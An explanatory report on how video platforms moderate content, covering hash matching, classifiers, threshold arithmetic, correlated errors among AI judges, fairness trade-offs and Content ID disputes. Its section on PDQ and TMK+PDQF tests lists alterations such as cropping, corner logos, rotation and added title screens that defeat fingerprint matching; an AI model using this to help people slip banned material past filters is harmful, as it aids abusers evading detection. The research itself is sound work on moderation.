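# Lessons from video platform moderation for using AI models as content judges

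## How video platforms decide what stays up

Content moderation means deciding which user posts a website or app will keep showing, and removing, restricting or hiding the rest. On video platforms, software finds most of the videos that may break the rules and makes many of the decisions about them. According to YouTube's help pages, users upload hundreds of hours of video every minute. In one quarter, YouTube removed about 9.46 million videos, and automated systems first flagged 96.5% of them.

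Platforms have developed these moderation systems over two decades. The systems' record is now relevant to the newer practice of giving the same decisions to general AI models that can process images, sound and a written policy.

### One video, from upload to appeal

Suppose a user uploads a four-minute clip of a street fight, with shouting on the soundtrack and a caption. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) describes the usual order of events after an upload, though individual services depart from it in places. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, based the report on two years of talks with six companies, including Meta and Google.

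The platform first checks the clip against known banned material. It computes a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone slightly alters the file, and looks for it in a hash bank, a list of fingerprints of that material. TikTok uses lists from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and the Internet Watch Foundation to detect child sexual abuse imagery, according to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). If the fingerprint matches, the platform blocks the upload.

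Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach's *Algorithmic content moderation* distinguishes matching, which checks whether two files show the same thing, from prediction, which checks whether a file belongs to a category such as spam or hate speech. Matching takes very little computation, but it cannot catch footage that nobody has reviewed before. It also relies on earlier review decisions. When YouTube's software removes a re-upload, it records the reason given for removing the original, if there is one, and a mistake in that first review would presumably carry over to the copies. A match also gives no information about why someone is showing the footage.

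If the street fight video is new, it goes on to the classifiers. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score content for one kind of violation. YouTube trains its classifiers on past human reviews. TikTok runs several detectors side by side: vision models look for objects such as weapons and hate symbols, audio systems look for sounds that resemble earlier violations, and language models read titles, comments and hashtags. Such systems often receive speech as a transcript. Unlike the hash bank, a classifier can score a video that no one has ever judged. But the score is a probability, and Ofcom points out that many harmless items also get some probability of harm.

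The system then compares the score with a threshold and acts if the score is higher. In effect there are often two thresholds. The platform automatically removes videos that score above the higher one and sends those that score between the two to a person. YouTube says its systems normally flag videos for a trained reviewer and that automatic decisions are the exception. TikTok reserves automatic removal for the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity, but that category must be wide. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that in the European Union in the second half of 2025, TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content before any person had looked at it. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) gives 94.1% for the following six months.

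Automated scanning lets a platform remove content quickly. Over 96% of the videos and other content that TikTok's automation removed in 2024 had no views yet. If a scan takes seconds, it makes little difference whether it runs just before or just after publication. What happens to a doubtful clip while it waits for a reviewer matters much more. Many services leave it up, perhaps showing it to fewer people. Ofcom treats this as a trade-off, since fewer permitted videos are removed by mistake but more people see the ones that break the rules.

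Meta ranks items for human review by how likely they are to break the rules, how fast they are spreading and how severe the harm would be, rather than by order of arrival. These criteria can conflict. Ofcom gives the example of one item that is very probably vicious hate speech and gets 100 views an hour, and another that is less certain to be harmful, and only mildly so, but gets 10,000 views an hour and rising. Someone has to decide in advance which one a moderator sees first. Hiring more people shortens the wait but never empties the queue, because there are always more lower-scoring items that might be worth reviewing. User reports go into the same queue, and TikTok may also send videos back to moderators once they become popular.

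The reviewer can weigh a video's purpose, which the earlier stages do badly or not at all. YouTube allows some otherwise forbidden material if it has an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic aim. A reviewer who sees that the street fight opens a news report on policing can leave it up. The reviewer can also restrict a video instead of removing it, with an age limit, for example, or a warning screen with comments and sharing switched off.

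If the clip comes down, the platform notifies the uploader, who could not contest the removal without knowing about it. YouTube emails the uploader a reason and, except for privacy removals, a link to appeal. A first violation brings a warning. The next brings a strike, which stops new posts for a week, and three strikes within 90 days end the channel. In the EU, platforms also file statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act, the bloc's law on online platforms. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* for one TikTok video posted on 8 May 2026 sets out the misinformation rule, lists 29 countries where the decision applies and records that TikTok found the violation by automated means.

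Uploaders can explain their videos only at the appeal stage. A person reviews the appeal, and at YouTube that person is a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision. TikTok wrongly penalised an educational video about misinformation made by the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* attributes the mistake to a system that reacted to keywords or themes without accounting for the video's intent. The charity inferred this from outside TikTok, but appeals exist to catch this kind of mistake. They do much less about videos that are wrongly left up. Some services let users contest a decision to leave a video up, but if nobody notices a violating video, there is no decision to appeal.

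### Why video is harder than text or still images

A text classifier can usually process a whole post, and an image classifier can process a whole image, but a ten-minute video at 30 frames a second has 18,000 frames plus a soundtrack. Analysing all of it takes a lot of computation, so systems take samples. *Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021) describes how Microsoft's moderation service divided a video into shots, picked key frames and ran a still-image check on each. This kind of check misses whatever happens between the key frames. It also misses anything that depends on order. For example, a person climbing up a ladder appears to be climbing down if the software gets the sequence wrong.

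Moderation systems can also miss violations when they process a video's speech and images separately. Speech recognition can turn "porn" into "born", and the text classifier that comes next cannot recover the lost word. Such errors are more common with background noise and with accents and languages that have little training data. Other violations are only apparent when speech and images are considered together. A shot of a school gate and a voice reading out a date are each harmless, but together they may be a threat, and separate classifiers for frames and speech could score both low.

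The meaning of both still images and video also depends on context. A picture of blood may show an assault or come from a film about surgery. In video, the context may be minutes away from the flagged frame, as when a narrator shows a propaganda clip and rebuts it afterwards.

In a live broadcast, the platform has no finished file to review. It has to judge an event before anyone knows how it ends, and do all the analysis above at once and quickly. In 2019 Facebook executives reportedly thought AI was still years from moderating live video at scale. That forecast, like much of what Shenkman and colleagues wrote about accuracy, came before models that process frames, sound and transcript together, and it should not count as evidence about current systems. Newer models still have to judge live events under time pressure.

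### The basic measures

We can define the terms with an invented example. Of 10,000 uploads, 100 break the rules. The platform removes 120 videos, of which 80 broke the rules and 40 did not. Uploaders appeal 30 of the removals, and the platform restores 6 of those videos.

| Measure | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of content, or of views, that breaks the rules | 100 of 10,000 uploads, or 1% |
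| Threshold | Score above which the system acts | The platform removes every video that scores above 0.9 |
| Precision | Share of removed items that really broke the rules | 80 of 120, or 67% |
| Recall | Share of rule-breaking items that the system caught | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of permitted items that the platform wrongly removed | 40 of 9,900, or 0.4% |
| Reversal rate | Share of appealed removals that the platform undoes | 6 of 30, or 20% |

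The same 40 mistakes are a third of all removals but a tiny fraction of permitted videos, so an error rate means little unless the reader knows what it is a share of. If the platform raises the threshold to 0.95, it will normally remove fewer permitted videos but miss more that break the rules. All of these figures except the threshold and the reversal rate also require a reference label, which is a verdict, usually from trained people, used to score the system's decisions.

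TikTok stated in its EU report that 97.6% of its automated decisions were later confirmed as accurate. This figure measures precision, so a system could reach it while missing most violations.

YouTube publishes a "violative view rate", an estimate of the share of all views that went to videos that break its rules. To produce it, YouTube has reviewers judge a sample of viewed videos. In the first quarter of 2023 the rate was 0.08 to 0.10%. Because the rate counts views, a single popular video can affect it more than thousands of obscure ones. The rate excludes spam, and it excludes livestreams unless they later become ordinary videos. The published margin of error doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes.

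The reversal rate is the easiest of the six to misread. YouTube's *Appeals* page reports that uploaders appealed 482,453 removals in one quarter and YouTube reinstated 72,301 videos. That is 15% of appeals but under 1% of the roughly 9.46 million removals, and some of the appeals concerned removals from the previous quarter. Neither percentage is the share of removals that were wrong, because most uploaders never appeal and those who do are not a random sample. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports a higher rate across platforms in the EU, 30% of 165 million appealed decisions, which include decisions on accounts as well as content. When YouTube's rate was 22%, its creator liaison Matt Koval argued that a very high rate would point to many wrong removals and a much lower one to a company that never corrects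 itself (Tubefilter, 2020). He had an interest in saying so, but he was right that the rate can rise either because more removals are wrong or because the platform corrects more of its mistakes.

### From fingerprints to AI judges

Platforms first used matching, which compares uploads with known material. YouTube licensed copyright-matching technology from Audible Magic in 2006, Microsoft developed PhotoDNA to find known child abuse images, and the large platforms later pooled digital fingerprints of terrorist material. Trained classifiers followed, and by 2019 YouTube credited machine learning with flagging 98% of the videos it removed for violent extremism. From about 2024, platforms began adding large multimodal models, which take in images, video frames, sound or transcripts as well as text. TikTok, for example, uses them to extract factual claims from videos for moderators to check.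 Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would cut back on outside moderators as it did so.

These newer models can serve as AI judges, meaning general AI models that read a written policy and decide whether a piece of content breaks it. A classifier isn't given the policy. Instead, people label thousands of examples, and training adjusts the model until its scores reproduce the labels. The resulting check is fast and takes little computing power, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes that a change of policy usually means training the model again. If a platform decides to permit amateur boxing but keep its ban on street fights, people must collect and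 label new examples of both for the classifier, whereas with an AI judge they only have to edit a sentence in the policy.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents two models that work this way. The developer supplies the policy when the model judges content, and can read the model's reasoning afterwards to see how it reached its verdict. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and the policy-reading models can be slow and use a lot of computing power. These limits make it appealing to use a cascade, a chain of checks in which a fast, light check decides which content goes on to a slower, more demanding one.

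The public rules are often only part of what moderators work from. Ofcom found that some companies keep longer internal guidelines with extra definitions, exceptions and examples. A classifier trained on reviewers' labels learns some of this internal practice, along with the reviewers' habitual mistakes. An AI judge given only the public policy doesn't pick up the internal practice or the mistakes.

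An AI judge can moderate uploads, replacing either the classifier or the reviewer in the process above. It can also serve as an output filter, checking what another AI system has produced before the user receives it. OpenAI offers its models for judging AI replies as well as users' messages. An output filter has no uploader to notify, and a user waiting for a reply leaves little time for human review. But the platforms' experience is still relevant to output filters, because in both jobs the judge has to pick out violations from a much larger flow of permitted material and can fail by blocking too much or too little.

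The evidence on how well these methods work varies widely in quality. Some of it is arithmetic about rare violations, which applies to any judge, human or machine. Researchers have tested matching systems on altered videos, and case reports describe how footage of real attacks got past them. Platforms also publish figures that they choose and define themselves. We can learn more from cases where companies abruptly changed how much they automated, and from outside audits of whose posts the systems get wrong. Controlled comparisons give human reviewers and multimodal models the same task. The newest and least settled evidence comes from field reports by platforms and AI companies that already use such models.

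## What the arithmetic of rare violations implies

Suppose users upload a million videos and 0.2% of them, or 2,000, break the rules. A judge with a recall of 90% removes 1,800 of these. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also removes 9,980 of the 998,000 permitted videos. Only 15% of the 11,780 removed videos broke a rule.

The judge still decided 99% of all uploads correctly. But a judge that never removed anything would be right about 99.8% of them, so overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure here. Catching all 2,000 violations at the same false positive rate would raise precision only to 17%. To reach 90% precision at the original recall, the judge could make only 200 wrong removals, which means a false positive rate of about 0.02%, one-fiftieth of the current rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) reached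 the same conclusion that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that detects break-ins to computer systems.

These figures are invented, although YouTube's estimate that 0.08 to 0.10% of views go to violating videos suggests that 0.2% is plausible. Anyone using this arithmetic has to measure the actual rates, and rates from one collection of videos may not hold for another.

Precision depends on the mix of videos as much as on the judge. The same judge would have a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the items break the rules. *Baszta* (2026), a paper about a Polish safety classifier, uses one test set that is 44% harmful and another that is 100% harmful, where false positives are impossible. It contrasts these with an earlier test on real user traffic, only a few percent of which was harmful. In that test, two classifiers had precisions of 11% and 32%, while a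 third had 78%. Policy differences may explain part of the shortfall, since Qwen3Guard, the classifier with 11%, also covers categories such as privacy and elections that the Polish rules leave out.

The events a judge looks for can be even rarer in chatbot conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, a judge with the rates above would find 90 of these and wrongly flag 9,999 others. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, and accepts some false positives to get useful recall.

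In 2018, the UK government confused the number of videos a detector would flag wrongly with the number it would flag in total. In *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, the Home Office announced a detector that caught 94% of Islamic State propaganda with "99.995% accuracy", and stated that only 50 of a million random videos would need human review. Channel 4 FactCheck's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists* pointed out that the 50 were only the wrong flags, and that reviewers would have to look at every flagged video to find them. If the million included 100 propaganda videos, they would have to review about 150. The Home Office conceded the point. If the million included only 10 propaganda videos, most of the videos flagged by the same detector would not be propaganda.

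The accuracy figure also came from random videos, most of which presumably look nothing like propaganda. If 1,000 of the million videos were news footage from Syria and all 50 mistakes were among them, the false positive rate for that footage would be 5%. The developer told FactCheck that he didn't know whether the tool flagged such footage more often.

### Where to set the threshold

Whether a precision of 15% is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Call the cost of a wrong removal c_FP and the cost of a miss c_FN, and let p be the probability that a particular video breaks the rules. Removing the video has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP. Leaving it up has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Removal is the cheaper choice when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

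p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The rule goes back to *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives it step by step.

Suppose a miss does nine times as much harm as a wrong removal. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so the platform should sometimes remove a video that is probably fine. If a video has a 15% chance of breaking the rules, for example, removing it does 0.85 units of harm on average and leaving it up does 1.35. By this standard, the judge with 15% precision prevents more harm than it causes. Its wrong removals do 9,980 units of harm, whereas leaving all 11,780 videos up would have done 16,200. But precision is an average over everything the judge removed, and the rule applies to each video separately. Some of the 11,780 may have had less than a 10% chance of breaking the rules,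 and the platform would have done better to leave those up.

The ratio of nine is a value judgement. A platform might set it far higher for child abuse imagery and below one for swearing. It also has to measure both costs from the same baseline, which Elkan warns is easy to get wrong. Ling and Sheng assume that the costs are the same for every item, but for videos they clearly aren't. A video's popularity leaves the threshold unchanged only if it raises both costs in the same proportion. A missed violation does more harm if ten million people see it than if nobody does, which on its own would call for a lower threshold, but wrongly removing a popular video also deprives more people of it.

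The rule also works only if p is a real probability, so that out of a hundred videos with a score of 10%, about ten break the rules. Scores can stop matching these frequencies when prevalence changes, and Elkan gives a correction. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of violating and permitted videos. A score of 90% then means odds of 9 to 1 that a video breaks the rules. At a prevalence of 0.2%, permitted videos outnumber violating ones by 499 to 1, so the odds become 9 to 499, a probability of 1.8%. That is well below the 10% threshold, which only an original score above 98% would clear. The correction assumes that both violating and permitted videos on the platform resemble their counterparts in training.

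A platform using an AI judge would have to check the model's confidence against labelled examples. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as moderators, found that specialised moderation models were better calibrated than general-purpose ones, which wrongly flagged 33% of harmless items on average. The specialised models raised fewer false alarms, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 35% and 50% of harmful items respectively. These rates could be very different on ordinary uploads.

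A platform can also pay for human review. If a review costs 0.2 units and the reviewer is always right, it is worth paying for whenever both automatic options have an expected loss of more than 0.2 units. In this example, that happens when the probability of a violation is between 2.2% and 80%. Platforms use a similar pair of thresholds in practice. The range between the thresholds narrows as reviews become more expensive, and it disappears when a review costs 0.9 units.

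The review site Yelp hides every video that scores above its thresholds and has staff check it, which keeps recall high and still lets Yelp restore permitted videos. At the rates in the running example, staff would check 11,780 videos to find 1,800 violations. Yelp acknowledges that large volumes of false positives can frustrate staff.

### Chains of checks and second opinions

Suppose the first check in a cascade sends 95% of violating videos to an AI judge, which catches 90% of them. Their combined recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Of the 2,000 violations, 1,900 reach the judge and it catches 1,710. Even a perfect judge could not raise recall above 95%, because it never receives the other 100.

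False positive rates multiply as well, which is why a cascade is attractive. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare describes a face detector whose three stages wrongly pass 50%, 40% and 10% of the non-faces that reach them, so only 2% get through all three. In the video example, suppose a first check sends 5% of permitted videos, or 49,900, to the judge. If the judge wrongly removes 0.4% of those, or about 200, the platform gets close to 90% precision, even though the judge's false positive rate is twenty times the 0.02% it would need on its own.

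The permitted videos that reach the judge already looked suspicious, though, and the judge may do worse on them than on ordinary uploads. The platform therefore has to measure the judge's rates on videos that the first check flagged. If the judge's 90% recall came from a test on all violating videos instead, the combined recall could be anywhere from 85% to 90%.

Alternatively, a platform could show every video to two judges and remove it if either one objects. Suppose each judge misses 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, 1% of violations get past both, which is 20 videos. If they miss exactly the same videos, the second judge adds nothing and 200 get past. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for the cases in between. For two judges with the same error rate e, it reduces to:

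joint error rate = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two judges' errors, 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers on language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The average was 0.39, and the nine judges together carried about as much information as two independent ones. If the same correlation held for violating videos, both judges would miss 4.5% of them, or 90.

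Shared errors matter even more if the platform tries to reduce wrong removals by removing a video only when both judges flag it. The table is based on the original false positive rate of 1% and the assumption that wrong flags are as correlated as misses.

| Correlation of errors | Violations both judges miss | Permitted videos both judges flag | Precision if both must object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 20 | 100 | 94% |
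| 0.39 | 90 | 3,953 | 30% |
| 1 (identical) | 200 | 9,980 | 15% |

There is only weak evidence that pairing models from different developers solves the problem. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge factual claims. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activations, the share rose slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more errors, even across developers. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. That figure can't be used in the formula, because a yes-or-no verdict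 has only one wrong answer. None of these studies tested video moderation, so 0.39 is only a placeholder for the correlation between multimodal judges.

### Why recall is hard to measure

The calculations so far assume that recall is known, but it is hard to measure. In the high-precision version of the example, the judge removes 1,800 violating videos and 200 permitted ones. To estimate precision, reviewers can check a sample of these 2,000 removals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the company's use of this method. To estimate recall, reviewers must also estimate how many violations remain among the 998,000 videos still online. There are 200, so a random sample of 10,000 videos would contain about two.

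By chance, the sample could easily contain no missed violations or five. Estimated recall would be 100% with none and 78% with five. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 20 missed violations and would still leave recall uncertain between roughly 87% and 94%.

Those ranges assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly label just 0.1% of permitted videos as violations, they will report about ten false violations in the sample of 10,000 alongside the two real ones, and the estimate of recall drops to 60%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, in estimating the share of views that go to violating content. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about as many false detections as real ones. Analysts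 can subtract the expected number of false detections, but any error in the estimated false positive rate then causes an error in the result.

Because violations are rare, Pinterest samples content more often if a model scores it as likely to be harmful, and gives each such item less weight in the estimate. This doesn't bias the result, and it puts 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample. Even so, Pinterest has an AI model label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area. The method is weakest for violations that get low scores, because they rarely enter the sample and carry a large weight when they do. In Pinterest's simulation, relying too heavily on the scores made the margin of error almost three times wider.

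Using an AI model as the labeller also brings back the problem of shared errors. If the labeller misses the same videos as the judge, the platform counts those videos as permitted and overestimates the judge's recall. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules, which should help to the extent that their errors differ.

### Why error rates differ between groups

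If two groups of users, such as speakers of different languages, break the rules at different rates, an imperfect judge cannot be equally reliable for both on every measure at once.

Write π for prevalence, P for precision and R for recall. Out of N videos, πN break the rules and the judge correctly removes RπN of them. For every correct removal there are (1 − P)/P wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong removals by the (1 − π)N permitted videos gives the false positive rate:

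FPR = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − P) / P] × R

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to analyse software that predicts which criminal defendants will reoffend. In moderation, suppose two groups each upload a million videos, and the judge has 90% precision and 90% recall for both. If 0.4% of the first group's videos break the rules, the judge correctly removes 3,600 of that group's videos and wrongly removes 400. If 0.1% of the second group's videos break the rules, it correctly removes 900 and wrongly removes 100. Both groups have almost a million permitted videos, so the false positive rate is about four times as high for the first group.

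The platform could instead hold the false positive rate at 0.02% and recall at 90% for both groups. Precision would then be 95% in the group with more violations and 82% in the other, so a removal in the second group would be much more likely to be a mistake.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about the scores themselves. In moderation terms, the result concerns three conditions: a given score means the same probability of violation in each group, violating videos get the same average score in each group, and permitted videos do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same prevalence. The theorem also applies to human reviewers. An approximate version of it allows the conditions to come closer to holding when violations are rare, because prevalences of 0.4%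 and 0.1% are close in absolute terms. The false positive rates in the example differ by only 0.03 percentage points, but a permitted video in the higher-prevalence group is still four times as likely to be removed.

These theorems don't show that a gap on a real platform is unavoidable. If precision and recall are equal across groups, a fourfold difference in prevalence accounts for a fourfold difference in false positive rates. An auditor who finds a tenfold difference needs another explanation for the rest. Each group's measured prevalence also depends on the reference labels. If reviewers mistake a dialect for abuse, they will count the judge's wrong removals of that dialect as correct, and the audit will overstate how often its speakers break the rules.

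## Tests of matching uploads to known videos

Platforms need perceptual hashes to find copies of known banned material because files change as people share them. When a service converts a file's format or adds a watermark, the result looks the same to a viewer but has different bytes. An exact hash such as MD5 would miss these copies because it turns a file's bytes into a short code that changes completely if one byte changes. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) describes such hashes as a way to identify exact matches.

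### How software makes and compares the fingerprints

Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) introduced PDQ for matching images and TMK+PDQF for matching videos, two methods that the company, now Meta, had developed and was giving away.

PDQ shrinks an image to a grey square of 64 by 64 pixels. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark down to fine detail. PDQ keeps 256 numbers that give the strength of the broader patterns. Each number above the median becomes a 1 and the rest become 0s, producing a 256-bit string. Compression mostly alters fine detail, so it changes few of these bits. PDQ also gives each image a quality score so that software can ignore pictures too uniform to identify, such as a black frame.

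To compare two images, the software counts the positions where their bits differ, a number called the Hamming distance. Unrelated images differ in about 128 of the 256 positions on average, and PDQ's designers treat a distance of 30 or less as a confident match. Chance alone would almost never produce a match between unrelated images, because 30 would be about twelve standard deviations below the average if the bits behaved like independent coin tosses. False matches are more likely to come from images that look alike, such as passport photos, which all show a head and shoulders against a plain background. The rate of false matches therefore depends on the collection of images.

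TMK+PDQF extends the method to video. It converts the video to 15 frames a second and computes the same 256 numbers for each frame as PDQ, but doesn't round them to bits. It then averages these numbers over the whole video. This plain average would be the same if the video ran backwards, so the software also computes averages with weights that rise and fall over time, which record when things appear. It first compares the plain averages of two videos, and compares the weighted ones only if the first score reaches 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1. For a match, the second score must also reach 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1.

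A simpler method, vPDQ, matches two videos by the number of similar frames they share, according to Meta. If it hashed one frame a second of the four-minute street fight clip, it would produce 240 hashes. A news report with 20 seconds of the clip would share about 20 of them. The platform has to decide whether that is enough for a match, and how close two frames must be to count as similar.

### Which alterations the fingerprints survive

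Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested both released methods on 225,887 images and 3,366 videos from ten Australian police investigations into child abuse material. They altered each file in several ways and checked whether the software still matched it to the original at the recommended thresholds.

| Alteration | PDQ on images | TMK+PDQF on videos |
|---|---|---|
| New file format | Matched 99.96% | Matched reliably |
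| Lower resolution | Matched nearly all at 256 pixels on the longer side, missed many at 64 | Matched reliably at half size |
| Opaque logo in a corner | Missed just over half | Performed poorly |
| Cropping | Usually missed images that had lost even 5% | Unlikely to match videos that had lost over 20% |

Short text in a corner of an image rarely prevented a match, and neither did heavier compression of a video. Rotating an image by more than about five degrees usually prevented one. Adding a five-second title screen to the start of a video also sharply reduced matches, even though it covered none of the original footage. Counting shared frames, as vPDQ does, should work better in that case. Dalins and colleagues did not test added borders, but these would probably reduce matches too, because they shrink and shift the picture inside the frame.

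These tests are from 2019, and some of the alterations were severe. For instance, the logo was a quarter as large as the image's shorter side, which the researchers call an extreme example. They also suggest treating cropping and rotation as deliberate attempts to avoid detection. That is less convincing for video platforms, because people have ordinary reasons to crop a widescreen clip to fill an upright phone screen, which removes about two-thirds of the picture.

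PDQ can generate extra hashes for flipped and rotated versions of an image, but the closest of these still differed from the hash of a cropped copy by about 57 bits on average. To catch such copies, a platform would have to raise the matching threshold to nearly 60 bits, which would slow searches and produce more false matches. PDQ's designers claim robustness only against changes not intended to defeat it, but after the 2019 Christchurch attack, people re-uploaded the footage in many altered versions.

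### Comparing videos with a multimodal model

*MatchLM2Lite* (Fan, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed by researchers at TikTok that compares two videos more fully. It looks for "reproduced" videos, which add little or nothing to a video already on the platform. TikTok's policy doesn't set a fixed amount of copying that makes a video count as reproduced. Trained annotators decide whether enough original value remains, and the model learns from their labels.

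The system has two models. The larger one, MatchLM, is a multimodal language model that receives frames, sound and text from two videos together and scores the pair. Running it on every upload would take too much computing power, so the researchers trained a smaller model, MatchLite, to reproduce both the human labels and MatchLM's outputs, a technique called distillation. MatchLite needs about a thirtieth of the computation. When someone posts a video, a search tool finds the most visually similar video on the platform, and MatchLite scores the pair. A high score makes the new video less likely to appear in recommendations but doesn't remove it.

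The researchers had 800,000 labelled pairs, of which 4.77% were reproductions. They set each version's threshold for 80% precision, so that one flag in five was wrong, and measured how many reproductions it caught.

| Version | Recall at 80% precision |
|---|---|
| MatchLite, images only | 43.4% |
| MatchLite, images and text | 43.6% |
| MatchLite, images and sound | 54.6% |
| MatchLite, images, sound and text | 55.5% |
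| MatchLite, with extra training and distillation | 66.9% |
| MatchLM, with extra training | 75.9% |

Most of the benefit of adding other signals came from sound, which image hashes ignore. Without training on the company's labels, neither GPT-4o (November 2024 version) nor the newer Qwen3-VL-Reranker reached 80% precision at any threshold. Training on the labels raised the Qwen model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 56 to 77 out of 100.

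MatchLM scored 99 on two public tests of plain video copying but 79 on TikTok's own task. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that recognising footage is now easier than deciding how much a new video adds to it. That decision is a judgement about policy, so the model can make the same kinds of mistake as any other AI judge.

The recall figures also exclude any copies missed by the search for visually similar videos, because the labelled pairs came from that search. The live system has the same limit, since MatchLite checks only the one candidate that the search returns. In a two-week trial on 10% of the platform's video traffic, the system reduced the rate at which people viewed reproduced videos by 2.5% compared with an images-only model, with no significant effect on how long people stayed. That improvement is much smaller than the table might suggest, although the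 trial measured views rather than the share of copies caught.

### Content ID claims and disputes

YouTube uses matching on a far larger scale to enforce copyright. Approved rightsholders supply reference files to its Content ID system, which makes fingerprints of them and scans uploads for matches. An audio fingerprint typically records which frequencies are strongest at each moment, so it can identify a song even when the pictures are different. YouTube says uploaders try to escape detection by shifting the pitch, mirroring the picture or putting a frame around it. It does not say how often Content ID catches these altered copies, but acknowledges that a system that matches too loosely in an effort to catch them will start to flag works that are merely similar.

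When Content ID finds a match, it automatically makes a claim on the video for the rightsholder, who can block the video or collect its advertising revenue. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives figures from YouTube's copyright transparency report. The system made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, for 4,454 active rightsholders. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. Uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of their appeals. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage at which a rightsholder has to sue to keep a video down, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

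Like YouTube's appeal figures, the 0.51% measures only how often uploaders objected. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes, but if just 1% of the undisputed claims were also wrong, there would be another 25 million mistakes. The wins are an imperfect count of errors too. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim expires if the rightsholder doesn't answer a dispute within 30 days, so some uploaders may have won only because nobody replied.

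Uploaders often have little reason to object. Rightsholders chose to earn money from over 90% of claimed videos rather than block them, and an uploader who earned nothing from a video loses nothing when someone else collects the advertising revenue. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* says that claims don't usually affect the uploader's channel. Other uploaders may be afraid to object. Katharine Trendacosta of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, quoted in Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online*, argues that creators depend on YouTube so heavily that they avoid anything that might endanger their accounts, and give up revenue or re-edit lawful videos instead.

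Uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals that rightsholders requested through YouTube's web form, almost twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. Part of the gap must come from worse requests, since YouTube's reviewers thought over 6% of the web form requests probably involved false claims of ownership. But these requests also take the video down, which gives uploaders a stronger reason to contest them.

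In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested Content ID by uploading several thousand videos in private mode. They report that it wrongly flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The researchers selected the videos, so these rates can't be applied to all 2.5 billion claims. Still, they make it hard to believe that errors are as rare as disputes. Bechtold and colleagues think the matching technology is advanced. They attribute the wrong flags to "copyright trolls", people who claim works they don't own, and most of the imbalance in enforcement to YouTube's rules on who may use the system.

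### When the bank contains a mistake

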